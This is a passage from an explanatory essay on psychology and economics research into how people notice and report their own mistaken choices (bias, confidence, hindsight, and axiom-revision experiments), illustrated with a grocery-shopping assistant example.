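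A better way to find out what people miss is to compare the influence they report with the influence researchers measure. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* did this with people who made judgements alongside an accurate, a biased or a random algorithm. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one (d = 0.57). But the biased algorithm had increased their bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy, so they under-reported the harmful influence relative to the helpful one. The comparison doesn't provide a hit rate, because participants gave an overall impression of each algorithm rather than picking out individual errors.

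### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, removed another ambiguity by having people judge their own decisions under different labels. More than 6,000 people took part in nine experiments. In the first, participants rated how likely they were to rent fictional Airbnb listings, each with a star rating and a host with a distinctively white or African American name.

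The researchers then told participants that a host's race can bias such ratings. Some participants were shown their own ratings. Others were shown their own ratings but believed that an algorithm or another person had made them, and a fourth group saw the output of a real algorithm trained on their ratings. Everyone judged on a scale from 1 to 7 how likely it was that race had influenced the ratings they saw. People saw more bias when they believed an algorithm or another person had made the ratings, even when the ratings were their own.

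Experiments on age, gender and attractiveness had similar results. Participants saw just as much bias in ratings they attributed to another person as in ratings they attributed to an algorithm, and were lenient only towards themselves, so the results were not simply due to distrust of algorithms. Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* adds that the result held when participants could earn a cash bonus by matching the judgement of someone else who saw the same decisions, and when they belonged to the disadvantaged group, such as women judging gender bias.

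The effect disappeared for influences that people consider legitimate. Participants were as willing to admit that star ratings had influenced them as to say that the ratings had influenced an algorithm. This fits both the introspective explanation, since people consciously consider stars, and the self-image explanation, since people aren't ashamed of preferring a well-reviewed flat. An assistant can therefore expect the shopper to be more open about the influence of price than about the influence of packaging.

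People can see more bias without seeing it more accurately. A participant who had ignored the hosts' names, for example, might wrongly detect racism in the supposed algorithm's ratings. In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings they had judged. They were more likely to do so if they believed the ratings came from an algorithm, and those ratings ended up less biased than the ones they knew to be their own. On average, then, the extra suspicion helped people reduce bias.

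### Predicting one's own implicit bias

Other experiments suggest that people know more about their biases than the blind spot implies. Many use the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly someone sorts pictures and words using two keys. For example, one social group might share a key with pleasant words while another shares a key with unpleasant words. Researchers treat faster sorting as a sign of a more favourable automatic reaction to the group paired with pleasant words. Psychologists long described these reactions as unconscious.

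*Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 studies in which people predicted their results before taking tests of their implicit attitudes toward five pairs of social groups. The average corrected correlation between a person's predictions and results was 0.56. It was 0.61 in the laboratory but 0.37 online, and 0.60 for students but 0.36 for the general public. The predictions seemed to reflect more than knowledge of how people usually respond. People can also predict their reactions to food. In *Awareness and Calibration*, which used baked goods, half of the participants had a correlation of at least 0.59.

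These findings are compatible with a blind spot, because the two kinds of study test different judgements. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* explains that to predict the pattern of their own results, people need to know only which of their stereotypes are stronger than others. To predict how they compare with other people, they also need to know how strong other people's stereotypes are. The shopper may know that she finds crisps harder to resist than biscuits, and still believe that adverts affect her less than they affect her neighbours.

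People may not make these predictions by introspection. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024), in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, point out that participants in earlier studies already knew a lot about the groups and could have inferred their results from that knowledge. They therefore created new attitudes in 4,448 people, pushing their automatic reactions and stated opinions in opposite directions. Participants' predictions were then either unrelated to their results or accurate only for people whose reactions and opinions still agreed. If people mostly infer their biases from what they already know about themselves, the shopper can probably report her old weakness for salty food but is less likely to notice the effect of last week's app redesign.

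People who know about a reaction may still not know what caused it or what it does. In *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects*, Gawronski and Corneille (2024) distinguish between awareness of an attitude, of its causes, and of its effects on behavior. Someone could know that they like a brand without knowing that an advert made them like it, or that their liking tipped a close choice. Gawronski and Corneille found surprisingly little strong evidence that people are unaware of any of the three. That should discourage an assistant from assuming that people are unaware of all their biases, but it doesn't show that people notice when a bias leads them to the wrong choice. The studies of predictions don't show this either, because they compare predictions with test results rather than with choices.

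### Asking about a pattern of choices

Some biases leave people little to notice, which is another reason not to treat silence as approval. The shopper's washing-up liquid is always the first one on the screen, and she has never complained about it. She would also have no complaints if she had compared every brand and liked this one best, so her silence doesn't show whether she prefers it.

The assistant could show her the record instead. A single purchase is almost no evidence of whether a brand's position affected her choice. But the assistant might find that she bought whichever brand was listed first in 36 of 40 weeks, and switched brands when the listing order changed. She can judge that pattern as she would judge a neighbour's.

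Showing her the record may not be enough, because participants saw less bias in their own Airbnb ratings when the ratings were labelled as theirs than when they were labelled as a program's. The assistant shouldn't pass off her choices as a program's, as the experimenters did. But it could show her what a program trained on her orders would buy next and ask whether anything looks wrong, since the real algorithms in the experiments also helped people see bias. It could also ask her to rank influences on her shopping, such as price, packaging and position, rather than ask whether she is easily influenced.

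Nobody has shown that this works for groceries, and Morewedge told Advanced Science News, in *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own*, that the research was still at an early stage. The experimenters also chose biases that many people disapprove of and named them in advance. The shopper may look at the 36 weeks in which she bought the first-listed washing-up liquid, agree that its position decided her choice, and say that she doesn't care which brand she gets. She would then have recognised the bias but have no mistake to report.

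## Noticing an error after the choice

People can know that a choice was wrong without knowing what caused it. A shopper taps the salted crisps on her screen and immediately realises that she meant the packet beside them. She knows this without being told, and without knowing whether tiredness or the screen layout caused the mistake. Psychologists call this ability error monitoring, and it works well for some kinds of mistake and hardly at all for others.

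### Errors people catch at once

*Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) describes experiments on error monitoring, begun by Rabbitt and co-workers in the 1960s, in which people reliably noticed and corrected their own wrong responses without feedback. They did this less well when the item they were judging disappeared sooner or the next one followed quickly. This suggests that people catch errors by continuing to process the evidence after they respond. Rabbitt compared this to a committee that acts before all the votes are in and discovers its mistake as the rest arrive.

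In the standard model of quick decisions, the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total for one option reaches a threshold, and the person then acts. Someone in a hurry sets a low threshold, so a little misleading evidence can trigger the wrong action, and the evidence that arrives a moment later exposes the error. More time helps much less if the evidence is weak. Yeung and Summerfield note that people are usually aware of their errors in easy, rushed tasks, but are rarely certain that they made a mistake in difficult ones. The shopper will probably notice that she tapped the wrong packet, but she is less likely to notice that she picked the worse of two wines she can barely tell apart.

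Van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016), in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, studied people as they changed their minds. Four participants judged whether a cloud of flickering dots was drifting left or right. They answered by moving a handle to one of four targets, which recorded both their choice of direction and whether they felt confident. The dots vanished as soon as the handle moved, so anyone who changed course after that had to be using the last 400 milliseconds or so of information, which the brain had received but not yet processed.

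Participants changed course on 2.0 to 8.8 per cent of trials. More than half of these changes affected only their confidence.

| Participant | Trials | Changed choice, confidence or both | Changed the choice | Corrected errors compared with spoiled correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,022 | 8.8% | 3.9% | More corrections (p < 0.001) |
| 2 | 9,023 | 4.5% | 1.7% | More corrections (p < 0.001) |
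| 3 | 9,018 | 2.0% | 0.7% | No significant difference (p = 0.084) |
| 4 | 5,000 | 8.3% | 4.0% | More corrections (p < 0.001) |

When participants reversed a choice, the last dots they saw had tended to move in the direction opposite to their first choice, as the model predicts. This result comes from only four people, but *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind* (Albantakis, Branzi and colleagues, 2012) also found that changes of mind improved the final answers of 14 people, especially at medium difficulty.

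According to the model that van den Berg and colleagues fitted, all four participants reversed a choice only when the evidence favored the other option by more than a slight margin. That reluctance protects sound choices but leaves some errors uncorrected. The assistant can be fairly sure that an order was wrong if the shopper corrects it within seconds, but it learns much less if she doesn't.

These experiments used simple tasks, and Yeung and Summerfield doubt that the findings will carry over fully to longer decisions in ordinary life. The evening crisps illustrate the difficulty. The shopper's reason for avoiding them is her aim of eating less salt, which late visual evidence won't supply. She has to remember that aim, or someone has to remind her, as when researchers show people that two of their choices conflict.

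### Confidence in matters of taste

The direction the dots move doesn't depend on what anyone believes, but no such fact settles whether crisps are better than nuts. Researchers who study confidence in matters of taste therefore have to decide what would make a choice correct.

One way to check a choice for error is to compare it with what the person said earlier. Plate, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making*, describe an experiment by De Martino and colleagues (2013) in which people bid for snacks, chose between pairs of them and rated their confidence. People were more confident when their bids for the two snacks were further apart, and their confident choices matched their bids more closely than their unconfident ones did. They apparently had some sense of when a choice conflicted with their own valuations.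 Folke and colleagues (2016) found that when the same pair came up again, people were more likely to switch if they had been unsure the first time.

Bids are an unreliable standard, though. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reanalysed the choices of 30 people who had first bid up to $3 for each of 60 snacks. The values that best explained their choices shifted during the session. If the shopper bids more for nuts and then picks crisps, she may have made a mistake or changed her mind while choosing.

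Plate and colleagues avoid this problem by treating confidence as a person's estimate of how likely they would be to make the same choice again. In their model, it depends on a ratio:

confidence = distance between the options in value ÷ how noisy the person thinks their own judgement is

Suppose crisps seem worth 1.5 more than nuts. If the shopper estimates the noise in her judgement at 0.5, the ratio of the difference to the noise is 3 and she feels almost certain. If she estimates it at 1.5, the ratio is 1 and she has some doubt. Some people's estimates of their noise are steadier than others', and the steadier the estimate, the better their confidence predicts what they would choose next time.

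Plate and colleagues recruited 128 people online to choose between smaller sums now and larger sums later, and between certain sums and lotteries. Participants rated how confident they were that each choice reflected their true preference. People with a steadier sense of how noisy their own choices were in one task tended to have a steadier sense of it in the other (a correlation of 0.58, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.29 to 0.80). The link with a task that involved judging the tilt of a pattern was weaker, and only one of four comparisons gave substantial evidence for it. So if a person's doubts about their grocery choices prove informative, an assistant might reasonably heed their doubts about holidays too, but it shouldn't use a test of visual judgement to decide whose doubts to heed.

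Self-consistency is a flawed standard because a person can repeat an error consistently. If tiredness makes crisps attractive every evening, the shopper is right to be confident that she would choose them again tomorrow evening. Her confidence can help the assistant find the random errors that the choice formula already allows for, but it won't reveal errors she makes consistently.

The wording of the question matters for the same reason. *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* asked 31 hungry people how confident they were of having made a good choice between snacks, whereas Plate and colleagues asked about true preference. The shopper could be sure that she wants crisps tonight and still doubt that ordering them is a good choice. If an assistant asks only "Are you sure?", it won't know whether her answer is about what she wants or about whether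 the choice is good.

### When confidence gets in the way

Confidence is an even poorer guide when people are sure of a wrong choice, because it also makes them slower to correct it. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, had people judge the direction of moving dots, rate their confidence, watch more dots and then decide again. The second set always moved in the same direction as the first, so it gave anyone who had been wrong more evidence for the right answer.

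The researchers also adjusted some displays to raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. The average boost was small, but among 28 participants, those whose confidence rose more tended to show a larger drop in how often they changed their minds (a correlation of −0.69). In another experiment, they recorded the brain activity of 25 people. After a confident choice, the signal that normally tracks incoming evidence grew faster if the new dots supported the choice and hardly responded if they contradicted it.

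People are usually confident because they have seen strong evidence, so some persistence is reasonable. Rollwage and colleagues therefore separated the advantage that earlier evidence gives a choice from any bias in how people handle new evidence. They found both effects, and the bias was larger.

Confidence also affects where people look for evidence. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, participants could freely inspect two options after making a first choice. They spent longer looking at the option they had chosen, especially if they were confident, and those who favoured it most in their looking were the least likely to change their minds. A shopper who is certain about a brand might read only that brand's reviews.

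But people can still notice their errors when they are confident. Nanjo and Aguilar-Lleyda (2026), in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making*, showed 34 people the same two circles twice and asked each time which was larger. Participants changed their answer on 12.0 per cent of trials when they had been relatively confident and on 20.5 per cent when they hadn't. With confidence and difficulty held equal, the odds of switching were still nearly four times as high after a wrong answer as after a right one. If the shopper withdraws an order she was sure about, the assistant should take that seriously, because she had to overcome her confidence to do it.

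### Once the outcome is known

Shoppers discover many grocery mistakes only when someone eats the food. By then the shopper knows something she didn't know when she chose, and that knowledge can distort her view of the choice. If she buys an avocado that turns out to be brown inside, for example, she may feel that she should have known.

Once people know an outcome, they overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. As Baron and Hershey describe the experiments, some people read about an event and its outcome, then estimated what others would have predicted without knowing the outcome. Their estimates for the actual outcome were higher than the predictions uninformed people made.

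Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) found an average effect of d = 0.60 among 890 people. In one of the failures, Seda et al. (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found the bias both when they compared people's judgements before and after learning the outcome and when they compared people who knew the outcome with people who didn't.

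Whether hindsight bias appears also depends on what researchers ask. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before it happened. The bias is probably real, but these results don't support discounting every complaint made after the fact by the same amount.

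Outcome bias is a separate problem, because it persists even when people know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey's first experiment had only 20 participants, who rated pairs of medical decisions that differed only in whether they succeeded. They rated the successful decision higher in 44 per cent of pairs and the failed one higher in 9 per cent. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), 692 people each judged one version of a case about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. He can expect to live to 65, or to 70 if an operation succeeds, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. Taken at face value, these figures give him an average of 10 more years without the operation and 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years with it, so by that measure the operation is a good bet whether or not he survives.

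Participants rated the decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). When the doctor had made it, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (d = 1.10). When the patient had made it, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* found a similar effect among 409 people (d = 0.73). Outcomes influenced even the 44 participants in the heart study who said that outcomes shouldn't count (d = 0.64), although the size of that effect is uncertain because the group was so small.

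These are large effects, but the average rating stayed above zero even when the operation failed, so people thought less of the decision but did not, on the whole, call it wrong. Participants were also judging strangers, and people may judge their own choices differently. A bad outcome may therefore often lower the shopper's opinion of a purchase without leading her to report a mistake.

The shopper might call her coffee a mistake even if nothing went wrong with the purchase itself, simply because a rival brand went on sale the next day. In Baron and Hershey's experiments with gambles, people rated a decision more highly when the rejected option turned out poorly.

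People can also blame chance for their own mistakes. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill* (Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), participants played a tablet game in which they had 800 milliseconds to hit a cartoon mole. In some periods they scored only if they hit close enough to its centre, and in others the score was random. The game switched between the two without warning, and after each result participants said whether it reflected their skill or chance. The 51 people in the main analysis attributed their successes to skill more often than their failures. When the score did depend on skill, they were worse at recognising this after a failure than after a success. They were also overconfident when they blamed chance.

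This is called self-attribution bias, and vanity after the event explains only part of it. A model of the participants' answers suggested that they thought the scoring area reached almost twice as far from the mole's centre as it did. Someone who believes that will see a near miss as a good hit that was unlucky not to score. When Okamoto and colleagues gave simulated players the correct area, much of the bias disappeared. Similarly, the shopper may blame the shop for the brown avocado because she overrates her ability to choose a ripe one.

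Outcome bias and self-attribution bias can both hide real mistakes, and outcome bias also produces false alarms. Suppose 20 of the shopper's last 100 purchases were mistakes, and 10 of those mistakes and 16 of the 80 sound purchases turned out badly. If she reports as mistakes only the purchases that turned out badly, and reports all of them, her hit rate is 50 per cent, her false-alarm rate is 20 per cent, and only 10 of her 26 reports are right.

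Now suppose she blames bad luck for a random half of the bad outcomes in each group. She then complains about 5 mistakes and 8 sound choices, so both rates halve, but the share of her complaints that are right stays at 38 per cent. Her complaints become more reliable only if she can tell bad luck from bad judgement. Participants in the mole game could do this to some extent, identifying the cause correctly 65 per cent of the time.

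The false-alarm rate also differs between people. In *Hindsight bias in depression*, people with more depressive symptoms judged bad outcomes in imagined everyday situations as more foreseeable and more inevitable, but didn't do the same for good outcomes. An assistant that believed every self-criticism could remove many things such a person had chosen sensibly.

### At once, afterwards or much later

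The shopper can report a mistake as soon as she has ordered, after she has eaten the food, or months later. An immediate report is best for slips and hasty choices, because she doesn't yet know the outcome and has had little time to invent reasons for the order. But she needs a moment to notice the mistake. Rabbitt found that people miss more errors when the next task follows quickly, so an app that jumps straight to the next item may keep her from noticing some of the errors it causes.

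Asking about one item at a time also helps. In *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, participants underrated their own performance. Judging individual answers rather than the whole task reduced this bias by about 5 percentage points, as did judging after answering rather than before. However, none of this will lead the shopper to report the evening crisps as a mistake, because the shopper is still tired and still wants them.

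After the meal, the shopper knows how the food tasted and whether anyone finished it. Developers also collect hindsight feedback, which is a rating given after the person has seen the results of a choice or, in some AI training, a simulation of them. This feedback is valuable when the person had something to learn. Baron and Hershey point out that someone who draws cards from an unfamiliar deck learns about its proportion of red cards, but learns nothing by drawing from an ordinary deck and putting each card back. If the shopper tries a brand of crisps for the first time and dislikes it, she has good reason not to buy it again. One brown avocado from a shop she has used for years should change her mind much less.

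The outcome does not show in either case that the original purchase was a mistake. A person who says "I won't buy that again" is talking about the next order, and the assistant can act on that without reclassifying the last one as a mistake.

Months later, she can see effects that don't show after a single evening, such as a high blood-pressure reading, and she is no longer in the mood she was in when she ordered. But by then she may have forgotten what she used to believe. In a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues, *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, people remembered their earlier estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, even if they had learned only about other items of the same kind. They also became better at estimating new items. What the shopper learns about salt could therefore improve her future choices while making her old ones look more careless than they were.

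Telling her about hindsight bias is unlikely to help. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct their earlier point of view might. Salmen and colleagues offer some support for this, finding that people who had judged an event in hindsight lowered their estimates when asked to judge it again as if they didn't know the outcome.

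An assistant can help with the reconstruction because it can store what the shopper saw and how sure she felt when she ordered. When she complains about the avocado, it could show her the photograph, the price and the reviews from that day, and ask whether she would order it again knowing only that. If she says yes, the assistant should treat the avocado as bad luck.

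## Experiments in which people mark their own choices as mistakes

The shopper can notice that an order conflicts with her aims only if she has both in mind. When she orders crisps on Thursday evening, she isn't thinking about the salt that concerns her when she writes her list on Saturday. Economists have run experiments in which people state a rule they want their choices to follow, make some choices, and then see any choice that breaks the rule side by side with it. The participants decide for themselves whether the choice or the rule was wrong.

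### A rule, a choice and a conflict

Suppose the shopper picks nuts over crisps one evening, crisps over crispbread the next, and crispbread over nuts the evening after that. Each choice looks sensible by itself, but together they break transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Economists call such rules axioms, and the standard theory of rational choice rests on a few of them. Decades of experiments show that people break these axioms, but they don't show whether people mind breaking them.

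Nielsen and Rehbeck ran an experiment with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They first showed each participant a series of rules, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. Participants could let a rule make a choice for them or make that choice themselves. Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked these choices because people often break the rules when facing them. Finally, participants saw each rule they had selected next to any lottery choices that broke it. They could change the lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. One decision, drawn at random, determined their payment.

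People may approve of a rule just because an experimenter has proposed it. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck paired each real rule with a control rule that prescribed the opposite. The control for transitivity gave C, rather than A, to someone who preferred A to B and B to C. Participants selected the real rules about 85 per cent of the time and the control rules about 10 per cent of the time. But selecting a rule didn't make participants more likely to follow it. They broke 30 per cent of the time the rules they had selected and 24 per cent of the time the rules they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

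Participants' lottery choices conflicted with a real rule in 468 cases. In 47 per cent of these, the participant changed the choices to fit the rule. In 13 per cent the participant dropped the rule, and in 37 per cent they left the conflict as it was. Where participants changed their choices, Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the original choices as mistakes, because people knew more when they revised them than when they first made them. The results varied widely between rules.

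| Rule | What it requires | Changed the lottery choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same way every time | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | Ignore a part that both lotteries share, whatever it pays | 55% | 0% | 41% |
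| Independence | Don't change your choice when the same third lottery is mixed into both options | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Pick the lottery that offers the better chance of reaching any given amount | 29% | 21% | 49% |

At the start, 90 per cent of participants selected dominance, more than any other rule, yet they corrected their violations of it least often. Dominance accounted for 194 of the 468 conflicts. In the other conflicts, participants changed their lottery choices about 60 per cent of the time.

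### Conflicts that people leave alone

Participants who left a conflict alone still wanted the rule to choose for them, even though their own choice went against it. Some of them were probably tired. Participants left 31 per cent of conflicts alone the first time a given rule came up for revision and 40 per cent the last time, though this rise could be chance. In a version where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they selected more rules, faced more conflicts, and left 33 per cent alone at first but 65 per cent by the end. Others may not have understood the conflict. The bottom three rules in the table all involve mixing lotteries, which is hard to picture.

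A person may also keep both the rule and the choice on purpose. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that a general rule can clash with a preference in a particular case without the person having to give up either. The shopper may want a low-salt rule and still want crisps on her birthday. But participants also left unresolved 33 per cent of their conflicts with the control rules, which few people could be attached to. Fatigue and confusion therefore probably explain much of the 37 per cent, and an assistant shouldn't treat an unresolved conflict as either a reported mistake or a defence of the choice.

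Some of the revisions are doubtful too. Participants who selected a control rule and broke it changed their lottery choices to obey it in 20 per cent of cases. Those who selected both the real and control versions of a rule changed their lottery choices to fit the real one in 40 per cent of conflicts and the control in 19 per cent. The real rules clearly had more appeal, but some people seem to obey whatever rule they are shown.

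This was more obvious online, where Nielsen and Rehbeck tested 500 people on independence alone. Participants changed their lottery choices to fit independence in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit the opposite rule at the same rate. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the rule, while people with above-average scores did each about equally often. Those who changed their choices to fit independence also responded faster than those who dropped it. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that fast revisions may reflect a strong preference for the rule, but the results for the opposite rule make it hard to treat these revisions as reports of mistakes.

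Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, in *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026), reanalysed the original data and repeated the experiment with 451 people, focusing on irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found that people regard violations as mistakes only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of more demanding rules even when someone points them out. This explanation fits consistency poorly, because that rule only requires people to give the same answer to the same question. However, the original data contain just seven conflicts with the control rule for consistency, so any comparison with that control would be weak.

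### Breaking a rule to avoid regret

People may also have a good reason to break a rule. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, asked people to choose between two lotteries that a single random draw would settle:

| Chance of the draw | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

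Both lotteries offer a 20 per cent chance of €30. A also offers a 42 per cent chance of €9, while B offers only 38 per cent. Choosing B therefore breaks the dominance rule and costs 36 cents, since A pays €9.78 on average and B €9.42. But if the draw falls in the last column, someone who chose A gets nothing and knows that B would have paid €30. Someone who chose B can miss out on at most €21. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42 per cent of 90 people chose B.

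B can be the better choice for someone who finds large regrets disproportionately painful. Suppose that missing out on an amount feels as bad as losing its square divided by 100, so that missing €9 costs 81 cents and missing €30 costs €9. Subtracting the average regret from each lottery's average payment gives:

A: 9.78 − (0.18 × 0.81 + 0.20 × 9.00) = 7.83

B: 9.42 − (0.20 × 4.41 + 0.42 × 0.81) = 8.20

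If regret grew in proportion to the amount missed, A would still be better. Armstrong proposed treating the regret people express after a choice as evidence of what they want. Here the person foresees the regret and gives up some money to avoid it, so avoiding regret is one of the things they want. Economists disagree about whether it is rational to want this. The shopper might buy eggs every week and throw half of them away because she once ran out while baking a birthday cake. A system that counted the wasted eggs would infer a mistake, but she might not agree.

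Herweg and colleagues redesigned the experiment so that such reasons could matter. They used four rules, which they called "choice assistants", and no controls. Participants could see what each lottery would pay for the same draw, either in a grid like the one above or in a list. At the end they could revise everything, including choices that already fitted the rules, and they saw all their choices relating to one rule together. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up wanting the assistant and changed the choices to fit, and as intentional if the participant ended up without the assistant and still broke the rule.

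The 237 participants, mostly students in Bonn, each produced one record per rule, or 948 in all. Of these records, 59 per cent contained no violation and 16 per cent were too ambiguous to classify. The remaining 25 per cent contained violations, of which about 70 per cent were intentional and 30 per cent were mistakes. This is close to the reverse of what Nielsen and Rehbeck found.

"Intentional" may be too strong a word, though. A violation counted as a mistake only if the participant changed something, so someone who turned the assistant down, broke the rule and clicked through the final screens without thinking would count as breaking it on purpose. Only 29 per cent of the intentional violations involved a change of mind about the assistant, so most came from people who had never wanted it. These people may not have rejected its rule, because, as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, someone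 who expects to follow a rule anyway has little reason to let the assistant choose for them.

Regret also can't explain most of these violations. Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people a plainer display that didn't reveal which prizes went with the same draw, so nobody could foresee what they might miss. Nobody broke the dominance rule, but for the other three rules between 71 and 87 per cent of the clear violations were still intentional. The consistency test in this display was to ask the same question twice, and 27 per cent of people gave different answers at least once. Someone who does that and sees no need to change either answer probably likes the two lotteries equally, in which case they have neither made a mistake nor defied the rule.

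### Why the experiments disagree

The results depend partly on whose violations the researchers count. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise their choices only if they had selected a rule and then broken it. The economists Humphrey and Kruse objected that this leaves out people who reject the rule from the start. When Herweg and colleagues also excluded these people, the share of clear violations that were intentional fell from 45 to 13 per cent for dominance, from about 74 to about 44 per cent for transitivity and consistency, and from 91 to 63 per cent for branch independence.

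Even so, the German and American participants behaved differently. In an earlier version of the paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) applied Nielsen and Rehbeck's analysis to the German participants who had seen the plain display. They changed their lottery choices in 11 per cent of 95 conflicts, dropped the rule in 36 per cent and left 52 per cent unresolved. For the same four rules, the figures in the American experiment were 44, 14 and 38 per cent. The contrast was greatest for transitivity, which both experiments illustrated with the same kind of drawing. The Americans changed their lottery choices to fit it in 66 per cent of 41 conflicts, while the Germans did so in none of 42.

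The control rules may be part of the reason, because an ordinary axiom looks obviously right next to a rule that reverses your preferences. Without that contrast, only 46 per cent of the people who later saw the plain display wanted branch independence, compared with 82 per cent in the American experiment. The wording may also have mattered. Nielsen and Rehbeck told participants that their choices were inconsistent with a rule, whereas Herweg and colleagues only reminded theirs of their choices and said what the assistant would have picked. People who saw all their violations of a rule together may also have concluded that the rule didn't suit them.

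The lotteries themselves differed too. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested dominance with pairs like this one:

| | First line | Second line | Third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 10% chance of $2 | 5% chance of $16 | 85% chance of $19 |
| Lottery B | 5% chance of $2 | 5% chance of $3 | 90% chance of $19 |

B is better because it replaces A's 5 per cent chances of $2 and $16 with 5 per cent chances of $3 and $19. But someone who compares the lotteries line by line will see A's $16 next to B's $3 and may pick A. That person has been misled and has every reason to correct the choice once they see the error, whereas someone who breaks the same rule to avoid regret has no such reason. How often violations are mistakes therefore depends on why people break the rule, so no single percentage applies to all cases. An assistant that finds two conflicting orders faces the same uncertainty, and would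 do better to ask the shopper about them than to assume a fixed rate of error.

### Arguments on both sides

Other researchers have tried to reduce the pressure to agree with a rule by also giving people reasons to break it. Slovic and Tversky did this in 1974 with puzzles about the sure-thing principle, which says roughly that whatever two options have in common shouldn't affect the choice between them. One of Herweg's pairs of lotteries shows why people resist this principle. The first choice is between €15 for certain and a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of €15, a 30 per cent chance of €24 and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. Both options include a 50 per cent chance of €15. In the second choice, that shared part pays nothing, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of €15 or a 30 per cent chance of €24. The principle requires the same preference both times, but someone might take the certain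 €15 in the first choice and gamble on the €24 in the second, where neither option is certain.

In one of Slovic and Tversky's experiments, participants read an argument for each answer before choosing. They rated the argument against the principle as more convincing, even in a puzzle where most of them followed the principle. The choices were hypothetical, but Humphrey and Kruse later repeated the work with real payments and many more people. Herweg and colleagues report that in the 2024 version, participants broke the principle systematically after reading the arguments but not before. This is hard to explain if people break the principle only because they don't understand it. But the arguments may also have influenced participants' choices, and nobody knows whether both did so equally.

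In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, and presented the same investments in several ways. For example, a gamble might appear in two stages or with the stages combined. If a student answered two versions differently, the researchers showed both answers and asked whether it made sense for them to differ, without using arguments or explicit rules. As a placebo, they mixed in pairs that the student had answered consistently.

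The 237 students who took part in two sessions, a few weeks apart, made their answers consistent in 46.0 per cent of the real conflicts but changed only 1.9 per cent of the placebos, so they weren't changing answers just because someone had asked about them. The screen still put some pressure on them, because it introduced a real conflict by saying that the student had chosen one option "but" later the other. Benjamin and colleagues recommend using "and" in future experiments. They think Nielsen and Rehbeck's design put more pressure on participants, because a simple rule is persuasive by itself and nothing on the screen reminded people why they might want to break it.

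Benjamin and colleagues also asked some of the students why they had revised their answers. In 45.7 per cent of cases, the students said they had made a mistake when they first chose. In another 38.4 per cent, they said answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both reasons as support for the rule, but the original choice was a mistake only when students gave the first reason. So an assistant that sees the shopper delete crisps from a saved order can't tell whether she regrets buying them before.

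When students kept different answers for two situations, they said in 56.8 per cent of cases that the situations differed enough to justify this, and in 24.9 per cent that they liked some of the options equally. Reflection didn't make students any more likely to follow one rule, that having turned down a safe investment earlier shouldn't affect a later choice. They broke it in 13.9 per cent of possible cases at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end. Some people may really care about what they gave up, as regret theory suggests, though a simple model of this didn't predict which way their choices shifted.

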